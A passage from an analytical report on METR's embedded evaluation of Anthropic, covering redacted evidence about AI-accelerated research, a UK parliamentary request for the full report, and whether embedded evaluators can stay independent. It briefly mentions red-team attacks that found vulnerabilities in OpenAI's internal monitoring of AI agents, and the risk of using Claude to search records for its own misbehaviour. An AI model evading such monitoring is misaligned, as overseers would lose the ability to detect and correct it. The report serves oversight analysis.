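This loss was significant, and odd because Anthropic's September plan had listed this figure among those it wanted embedded evaluators to monitor. A company whose research is twice as fast could use much of the gain for safety or almost none, and METR's findings about acceleration are compatible with either.

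Anthropic may have dropped the check for an ordinary reason. The split is hard to define, because training a model to follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more useful. But an imperfect measure would still have helped if METR had explained what it counted and applied the same rule over several months. A change in the safety share would have mattered more than its exact level.

METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa, but not over what it could examine. Anthropic could also turn down particular requests for information, although METR found the access better than it had expected. An evaluator can sometimes get around a refusal by using other evidence, but losing a whole topic is harder to work around when the company supplies most of the data. Under the October terms, the six researchers might be able to reconstruct part of the split from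 internal records of how much computing power each team had used, if Anthropic's own risk teams can see those records.

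## How much of what METR saw can the public check?

The public can partly check METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising. Anthropic redacted much of the other evidence, so the public can check very little of METR's reasoning about why the scores are rising faster or whether the acceleration will continue.

METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Readers can't work out from this how much of the full report is missing, because METR's statement covers only the most informative evidence.

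### What a reader can see

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table and notes in the text describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, so readers can tell which conclusions depend on evidence they cannot see. But METR also warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. For example, if the strongest evidence were that AI had taken over one particular kind of experiment, naming the experiment would reveal the finding, and METR might be able to write only that it had seen evidence about automation.

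The table below, which METR did not produce, combines METR's published summary with the accounts of Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Mowshowitz to show what information readers have on the main questions.

| Question | What readers have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are benchmark scores rising? | The estimate of 1.9 times, its confidence interval and the range from other analyses | Much of the internal test data behind AECI |
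| Does faster growth in training compute explain it? | METR's confident answer that it does not | Probably the detailed compute figures, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | METR's guess of about 80%, and remarks from a few staff | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh the explanations |
| Will a bottleneck stop further acceleration? | METR's conclusion that it found no likely one | The analysis of the various bottlenecks |
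| What did Anthropic believe in August? | Its private central estimate of just under 2, and the indicator that implied 1.97 | The rest of the private Risk Report |

Readers can check the benchmark estimate most fully. A chart that Mowshowitz discusses shows Anthropic's internal models in a different colour from its public ones. Someone could read the scores off the chart and recalculate the two rates, which would test METR's arithmetic but not whether the scores are accurate.

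The redactions seem to matter fairly little for the rate itself. METR's overall judgement of about 2 times is close to the published benchmark estimate, and its range is similar to that of the alternative analyses. Someone with only the published analyses would probably have reached much the same view.

The public can check less about the cause of the acceleration and its likely future, which arguably matter more to a legislator. If Anthropic sped up mainly by hiring, the effect might level off when the hiring did, but if AI caused most of it, each better model could help build the next one faster. On both points, the public has a guess and a conclusion from METR, without most of the analysis behind them.

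Mowshowitz infers that METR could publish only part of the case, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR found that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and evidence can be very informative to a specialist without settling the question.

That ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem. When experts could reasonably disagree about a figure, as METR's own team did about the rate, a second group of readers would be valuable. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Some of METR's own staff, such as Cotra, have to rely on it too.

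### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic described the redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It did not immediately comment when Chan and Huamani asked about the study on the day it was published. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish later defended the redactions on X. Brinsa reports that he called the details commercially sensitive and argued that they could show other labs how to go faster. He also conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

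Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, made the same argument and concession in a letter to a parliamentary committee on 4 December. White (2026) called the redactions a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

The explanations for the November redactions mention only other AI developers, whereas Anthropic also cited malicious actors when it argued for secrecy in October. Anthropic has not argued that the missing evidence would help somebody attack a computer network or make a weapon, which would be a much stronger reason to withhold it.

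Keeping the redacted passages from competitors could benefit the public as well as Anthropic. If they explain how to get more research out of AI, a competitor with worse safeguards could use them to speed up. Anyone who agrees with Amodei that the industry should slow down has some reason to want those passages kept secret.

The argument is stronger for methods than for measurements. A competitor who saw a figure for how much of some task AI now does would learn that the task can be automated, and perhaps that it is worth investing in, but not how to do it. The bottleneck analysis is a harder case. A list of what does not limit Anthropic's research could save a competitor a lot of money, but readers also need it to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

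Anthropic benefits from a safety argument that also protects its trade secrets. When METR published the study, the company was planning an initial public offering later that month, which Chan and Huamani reported could be the biggest ever. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have used redactions mainly to avoid embarrassment. It let METR publish its conclusion that the public Risk Report had understated the acceleration, along with private figures that supported it. It also let METR disclose that the company had dropped the planned check on how it divided its computing power. Anthropic could have redacted the figures and the news about the dropped check, since both were non-public.

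METR has not endorsed Anthropic's reason. In November it only recorded the company's explanation, whereas it had approved, on balance, of Anthropic's redactions to the 2025 pilot report. METR may have disagreed, had no settled view, or not been free to comment. It listed rights to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on them. It did not list a right to say whether the redactions were justified, although Anthropic had announced that right three weeks earlier.

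### Which rules governed the study?

The power to redact was also broader than the few predefined categories Anthropic had announced in October. It covered "any non-public information", which means nearly everything METR learned inside the company. METR reported the same power in its review of the Risk Report's section on automated research, which it published the same day.

The study most likely ran under terms METR and Anthropic had agreed earlier. METR's team started on 12 August, a month before Amodei promised employee-level access and two months before Anthropic announced its terms. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues also ran under older terms, although it came out after the announcement.

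But the study's terms also differed from the old ones. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, whereas METR mentions no veto over the November study. METR also linked its right to disclose redactions to the principles it had published on 14 October, when the study was nearly finished. METR and Anthropic may have amended an earlier agreement or negotiated separate terms for this project. Neither appears to have said publicly which agreement applied.

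A less charitable explanation is that Anthropic announced narrow categories for redaction, then claimed a broader power to redact when the findings proved valuable. The public record does not rule this out, but the dates make it less likely. The next report based on the six researchers' employee-level access should be a better test. If Anthropic can redact anything non-public from that report too, the October categories will have done very little to limit redaction.

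The October rules would probably have produced a fuller report, though perhaps not by much. One reported category covers passages that reproduce confidential intellectual property unaltered, which suggests that METR could have kept some evidence by paraphrasing it or replacing exact figures with ranges. METR could also have said which redactions it considered unjustified. But Anthropic would still have decided what belonged in each category, and it had already described compute and training information as commercially sensitive, so it might still have redacted many of the same figures.

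In October, Anthropic also wrote that it was having evaluators share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. The November study included the conclusions but much less of the evidence.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Six weeks before the study came out, Cotra argued in a personal capacity that evaluators should aim for "evidence transparency", publishing as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions. Outside scientists would still generally have to trust that evaluators were not lying about what they had seen, but they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluators' judgement.

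Cotra expects several benefits, including that AI companies could learn from each other's safety work. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so they rely mainly on what the others publish. Their researchers read each other's papers, system cards and risk reports for help with practical problems such as monitoring, but those documents often lack the detail needed to copy a method. A private programme for sharing evidence between companies could help in theory, but Cotra says people have tried this and found it very difficult.

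Publishing evidence would also let scientists outside the companies help set safety standards. A catastrophe would harm these scientists like everyone else, but they would gain much less than company employees from faster development. Cotra thinks their involvement would probably lead to standards with a very different balance between safety and speed.

Finally, outsiders could judge the evaluators themselves. If evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, they will find it harder to hide poor work, and companies will find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

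The arguments about outside scientists and about judging evaluators apply fully to the November study. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is the sort of judgement call that Cotra wants other scientists to be able to examine. An economist who studies research productivity, for example, might interpret the same records differently from METR.

The argument about companies learning from each other applies much less to the study. Cotra's examples are alignment training and monitoring, and the public generally benefits when a competitor copies a better safeguard. A competitor reading a study of research acceleration might instead learn how to build more powerful models sooner. This is a reason to expect more openness about incidents and safeguards than about research methods. The November redactions are therefore a poor precedent for a report on, say, how well Anthropic monitors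 its agents.

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, given limited staff time and redactions for intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on methodology but not the investigators' prompts or code. Cotra still thought that a careful reader of that report could interpret the findings about as well as Cotra could. Ten weeks later, METR told readers of the November study nearly the opposite. The most likely reason is that a record of what misbehaving agents did contains fewer trade secrets than a study of how a company improves its models.

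The main argument against pressing for more openness is that companies might respond by showing evaluators less. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the report couldn't be published without them. Chan and Huamani point out that most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies, so even a heavily redacted outside study is an improvement. But nobody outside the negotiations knows how many redactions were necessary. Anthropic might have given METR the same access with half as many.

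Anthropic could commit to releasing some of the redacted evidence on a set date, since details from October 2026 should be much less useful to a competitor a year later. White's letter offers no date. Later publication would help scientists judge whether METR had done good work, but it would do less for current oversight, which is Brinsa's main concern. Brinsa argues that if models are helping to build their successors, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

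### The request from Parliament

Another option is to show the full report to someone outside the company who agrees not to publish it. A committee of the UK Parliament has asked Anthropic for this.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already examining AI. In September it invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to a session on AI security on 13 October. Its proposed questions included whether companies should be allowed to decide for themselves if their models need independent safety testing, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

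Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to White on 27 November. He asked for the unredacted METR report by 4 December, or for an explanation of each redaction if Anthropic would not provide it.

White replied on the day of the deadline and declined to provide either the full report or the omitted information. He gave only one general reason for all the redactions. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, that the findings were serious, and that the committee was right to examine them.

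Byrne replied the same day with a second letter (Byrne, 2026). He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly by 5 December.

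The second request largely meets Anthropic's objection. The committee does not build AI models, so the report would help a competitor only if it leaked. Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak, because the committee's members, unlike METR's researchers, are not bound by a contract that protects Anthropic's secrets. The company could reduce the risk by letting members read the report in a supervised room without taking a copy.

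Most members of Parliament would also need help to judge evidence about how AI models are trained. The UK AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, and its staff could read the full report and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. The public would still not see that evidence, but a second organisation would have checked it.

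If Anthropic refuses again, the committee may not be able to do much, because Commons committees can formally demand documents but have few ways to enforce a demand against a company based abroad. The US Congress has more power over an American company, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

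## Can evaluators who work inside a company stay independent of it?

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to resident examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Both work on site, with access to internal records and regular contact with the staff they assess. But METR has only a contract and lacks the examiners' legal powers, and even examiners have sometimes become too deferential to their banks. METR has so far criticised Anthropic fairly freely, but whether it can keep doing so depends heavily on Anthropic continuing to give it access.

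### How resident examiners work

Several US agencies supervise banks, including the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees the largest ones. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for banks, says the OCC has more than 3,000 full-time examiners and the Federal Reserve has over 2,300. It also says that every large bank has resident examiners and that the very largest have hundreds each, though it calls its evidence for the hundreds anecdotal. The group has an interest in making supervision look burdensome.

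Examiners typically take one part of a bank at a time, such as its lending. They read records, question managers and write up their findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied how the OCC protects this process from the banks' influence. It reported that other OCC staff review the findings before the agency gives the bank its final conclusions (GAO, 2019).

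Bank supervisors can also act on what they find. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that they can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force it to change its managers or, in extreme cases, close it. According to the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网)'s account of the interview, Hill said this was a fundamental difference from Amodei's plan, because his evaluators could only investigate and report.

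| | Resident bank examiners | METR's six researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for being there | Law | A contract with Anthropic |
| Response to a serious problem | Orders that the bank has to obey | A published finding |
| What the public learns | Fairly little, since ratings are confidential | METR's conclusions, with some evidence redacted |
| Funding | Varies by agency. The OCC charges banks fees | Donations, and free use of AI models |
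| Number of people | Hundreds at the largest banks | Six |

The legal difference mattered when Anthropic dropped METR's check on how the company divided its computing power, because METR could do no more than tell its readers. A bank that told examiners halfway through an examination to stop looking at its loans would be in serious trouble.

One advantage METR has over bank examiners is that it can publish without Anthropic's approval. A bank's depositors and investors rarely learn what its examiners think of it. But supervisors can correct a bank in private, while METR has to hope that a public report will lead Anthropic, or someone with power over it, to act.

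The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, so the difference in funding is smaller than it looks. GAO lists this as a risk because a regulator may feel pressure to attract and keep the banks that pay it. But a bank must have some supervisor, and it can't stop paying just because it dislikes a finding.

### Does closeness soften supervision?

There is good evidence that bank supervisors learn things outsiders can't. Beyhagdi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied the confidential ratings of 2,593 US bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, and found that supervision produced economically meaningful information beyond what banks disclosed publicly. The amount depended on institutional features that affected examiners' access to "soft" information, which is hard to put into numbers, such as how well managers understand their own risks. This supports the idea that evaluators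 learn more when they can talk to people, though the study looked at supervision in general, not at the effect of working on site.

Getting that information can also make examiners less willing to criticise. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to write a confidential study of how it supervised banks. Bloomberg News reports on the study, which later became public. According to its findings, examiners stationed inside the banks needed to get along with the bankers in order to work effectively, and they often thought a "non-confrontational style" was useful for this. The study described "excessive deference" to the banks and a reluctance to press them to change.

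New York Fed officials asked for a frank investigation but then asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture", according to ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014). Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. ICBA represents small banks, which compete with large ones, so it had a motive to publicise the story.

The New York examiners had a legal right to the banks' records and still felt they needed the bankers' goodwill. METR has no such right, so it presumably needs Anthropic's goodwill more.

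Legal powers also don't guarantee good supervision. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, three fairly large US banks, failed in 2023. Tarullo (2026), a professor at Harvard Law School, notes an unusual degree of agreement that flawed supervision was to blame, and warns that similar weaknesses might be widespread. Hill also concedes that supervisors have failed to prevent major failures, and that after a crisis people often accuse them of having been too close to the banks. Even if Anthropic gave METR every power an examiner has, METR could still be slow to use them.

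Bank regulators have developed defences that METR could copy. The OCC moves the lead examiner of each large bank to a different bank every five years. It has also tightened its record-keeping rules, after GAO recommended that examination teams keep drafts of their key documents. Reviewers can then compare the drafts with the final version to see whether a criticism was weakened, and ask why.

Keeping drafts would be particularly useful at METR, because Anthropic reads its reports before publication. Someone bound by the same secrecy rules could compare the versions and tell the public whether any conclusion had softened. Rotating staff would be harder, because METR is small, newcomers would need months to learn Anthropic's systems, and everyone who rotated through the team would learn secrets that limited what else they could work on.

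### Social ties and a shared office

In a September essay, Gyges describes METR's closeness to Anthropic as the most serious problem. Much of the evidence comes from METR itself, which has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Its shared office at Constellation, a research centre, is another source of contact. Gyges argues that if METR had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be, it would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

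METR's candour counts in its favour, as Gyges acknowledges. AI safety is also a small field, so anyone who can interpret a frontier company's training records may well know some of the people who produced them, and an evaluator without such ties might be worse at the job.

But disclosure only tells readers that a bias may exist. Writing that a friend's safety work was careless is unpleasant, so an evaluator can easily decide that the evidence isn't quite strong enough to say so.

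GAO describes a subtler problem that it calls "cultural capture", in which regulators come to hold an industry's views, usually through shared education or experience. This might lead METR to overlook the same things Anthropic overlooks. If both assume that the main danger is a model hiding its aims, for example, neither may look hard for a more ordinary failure. Evaluators from another background would help more with this than stricter rules about friendship. Cultural capture probably wouldn't make METR complacent about AI in general, since both organisations think that losing control of it could be catastrophic.

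Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. The proposal is sensible and wouldn't require METR to name the six. The firm could check their relationships and investments in private, then publish how many conflicts it found and what METR did about them.

### Where METR's money comes from

METR's best reply to doubts about its independence is that donors, not Anthropic, pay for its work. Donations have grown quickly. The Audacious Project, which brings donors together, raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for work at METR (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in the previous six months.

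Gyges objects that some of METR's money is indirectly connected to Anthropic. Gyges writes that METR's most recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme, which got its money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

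If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it is about 14% of the total. METR could lose that much and carry on, so the grant doesn't make it financially dependent on Anthropic's investors. Donors who own shares in Anthropic may also want strict evaluations, either because they worry about the risk or because a disaster would make their shares worthless. Still, the connection would be easier to judge if METR named its large donors and said how much each gave and whether they own shares in AI companies.

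Gyges also argues that METR's refusal of cash means less than it seems to, because METR accepts free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. These can be worth a lot; in March, someone stole about $600,000 of credits from METR.

An evaluator has to use a model to test it, so free tokens for testing aren't much of a favour. But METR also uses companies' tokens for research and engineering, as Chan and Huamani report, and this is closer to a subsidy. METR could probably remove most of the objection by paying the normal price for any use that isn't part of an evaluation.

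Another reason to be careful with the tokens is that if the six researchers used Claude to search millions of records for signs that it had misbehaved, they would be relying on the model they were investigating. Anthropic would be reluctant to let a competitor's model read its records, so the six might have to check samples by hand. Using tokens to analyse data, as METR mostly did in the November study, was probably harmless, since a person can check a calculation about benchmark scores.

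Anthropic wrote in its October announcement that independent evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part. Its operational independence is harder to argue for, because its work inside the company requires access that only Anthropic can give.

Accenture has a more obvious conflict, because it is both a major customer of Anthropic and its paid evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the consulting firm already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation work, but the managers who run that business may care a great deal about keeping it.

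### The job offer and the next invitation

A member of the November study's team declined a job offer from Anthropic. Banking has long had the same problem of companies offering jobs to the people who examine them. In 1934 a US senator proposed banning moves between bank supervision and the industry, and an examiner testified that a ban would "ruin the morale of the force" because examiners had little to look forward to besides jobs in the industry. The senator eventually dropped the idea.

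METR told its readers about the job offer even though the person didn't take it. At least one bank regulator might have handled the offer less well. In a 2020 report, GAO found that the FDIC, which insures bank deposits and supervises about 3,300 institutions, had no process for asking departing examiners where they were going to work, so it struggled to decide whose past work to recheck.

The refusal is reassuring about that researcher, but the offer shows that Anthropic wants to hire the kind of people who assess it. Others on the team may reasonably expect an offer too, probably with shares in the company, and know that a reputation for being difficult wouldn't help. Anthropic could promise not to recruit METR's assessors while they are assessing the company or for a year afterwards. This would disadvantage the assessors, as the examiner complained in 1934, but it would remove the temptation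 rather than just disclose it.

The prospect of future access may influence METR more than job prospects do, because access affects the whole organisation. METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Gyges thinks METR's staff will be well aware that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice".

METR has some leverage, because Amodei named it as a suitable evaluator in his essay and Anthropic would look very bad if it expelled METR after a critical report. But Anthropic could punish METR without expelling it, by answering questions more slowly, turning down more requests for data or inviting a less critical evaluator to do the next study. METR might find it hard to prove that any of these was a punishment.

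### What METR's record shows

The strongest evidence of METR's independence is that it has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic, including its May 2026 review and its November finding that the public Risk Report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that cared mainly about being invited back would probably have softened both criticisms.

Anthropic gave METR more access in the autumn, after the May review. This weakens the argument that METR has to be polite to survive, though it is only one case.

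METR has also criticized OpenAI, another company whose cooperation it needs. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring after attacking it for three weeks.

However, METR has always agreed with Anthropic on the most important question, whether the overall risk was low. It has criticised Anthropic's reasons, measurements and wording, but none of these criticisms required the company to stop anything. A much harder test would come if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagreed. The company would have billions of dollars at stake, and METR's friendships and future access would matter more. METR may well stay independent in that situation, but its record so far doesn't show whether it would.

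### Staff and authority

Gyges objects that METR has only about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic employs thousands. But METR has been growing. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said donors' support had helped it hire researchers and an experienced chief operating officer, and it had also given full-time jobs to some of its contractors.

The comparison with banks is less damaging to METR when it accounts for company size. The largest US banks employ hundreds of thousands of people, so several hundred examiners come to roughly one for every thousand employees. Six researchers in a company of several thousand people is a similar ratio.

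Six people can't include a specialist in every field that matters, such as training, monitoring, computer security and biology. They also have to invent many of their methods as they go, whereas a bank examiner works from manuals and data that every bank has to report. Gyges writes that METR couldn't even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. That is true if it means everything Anthropic does, but METR can still investigate a few important questions well, as it did in November, if it chooses the questions itself.

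The objection about authority is harder to answer. Hill argues that if an AI company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and is free to ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department. Anthropic could set up such a department and call it that. Albert Ziegler leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has had early access to unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He agrees that evaluators have no power to stop a release, but thinks they can find risks the developer missed and force it to make an informed decision.

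Ziegler is describing a real benefit, and METR, unlike an internal compliance department, can publish its disagreements with management. METR has also never presented itself as a regulator. After its early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, it said it hadn't meant to claim to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. Gyges's complaint on this point therefore applies better to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than to METR's work, although Gyges also blames METR for not correcting Amodei.

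Irene Solaiman called for suitable expertise and consistent methods, but these may be hard to achieve soon because, as she also noted, testing a complete agent is still expensive and the methods are immature. Consistency matters for independence because others can catch a biased evaluator far more easily if they can repeat the work. If two teams run the same test on the same model and one reports half as many failures, somebody will ask why. Nobody can repeat METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, so readers have to rely on METR's character and skill.

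Beyhagdi and colleagues could test whether bank supervision was informative because examiners had rated thousands of companies on the same scale. Alongside their own investigations, embedded evaluators might start by reporting the same few measurements at every company, such as the share of internal AI agents that are monitored.

### Who else could pay, and who else could take part

Anthropic accepts part of the argument about money. When it announced its partnership with Accenture, it said that funding for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources. It said neither existed yet, so it would pay Accenture directly. In a pooled system, AI companies would pay into a fund and someone else would decide how to spend it, so Accenture's managers would have less reason to worry about upsetting Anthropic.

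A pooled fund would help much less if companies could still choose their evaluators, since an evaluator known for harshness might get no work. The fund's managers would have to assign evaluators as well as pay them. Companies would also have to keep contributing after a bad report, which is hard to guarantee without a law.

METR already has money from elsewhere, so a funding pool would help it less than it would help Accenture. The pool would be more useful to METR if it paid for METR's use of the models, replacing the free tokens, and if it also supported METR's competitors.

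Anthropic hopes to have several evaluators with employee-level access, and by mid-October was in early discussions with Hugging Face and several other organisations. Each evaluator would then have less reason to fear exclusion, because the others could report it if Anthropic removed one for being critical. Hugging Face would also bring different biases. It hosts many models that compete with Claude, so it might be too hard on Anthropic where METR was too soft. But Anthropic could give the most cooperative evaluator the best access, and the others would soon learn that they were expected to cooperate too.

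It would also help if other companies accepted embedded evaluators. METR would then lose less if Anthropic shut it out, and a company that refused all embedded evaluators would have to explain why its competitors could accept them. Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed the idea. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring, which was a step in that direction, but the work covered one defined task and did not give them an ongoing place in the company.

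METR couldn't do all of this work, because placing six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36, about as many as METR employs. Wider adoption therefore requires more evaluators, and probably some with less experience.

Requiring companies to house evaluators might also favour the biggest ones. Hill warns that continuous supervision is expensive, which can strengthen large businesses that can absorb the cost and make it harder for small competitors to enter the market. Some critics already accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety concerns to promote regulation that would protect them from competition. Limiting the requirement to companies that train the most capable models would reduce this problem, since any company that can afford to train one can afford to house a few evaluators.

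EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's proposal on government support, due by 15 December 2026, is to cover evaluators' funding and independence as well as their access. Anthropic does not seem to have published the proposal as of 5 December.

A legal right to stay is probably the most valuable thing a government could give evaluators. If Anthropic needed an outside body's agreement to end METR's access or withdraw a topic, METR could criticise the company with much less to lose. Evaluators could also report urgent findings to an agency with the power to act, which would answer much of Hill's objection without turning a nonprofit into a regulator.

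If government support came with the secrecy of bank supervision, the public could learn less than it does from METR now, because an agency might prefer to settle problems with a company in private. Any law would therefore need to protect evaluators' right to publish as well as their access. If Anthropic proposes only public funding and leaves companies free to choose and dismiss their evaluators, METR would still have to worry about whether it would be invited back.
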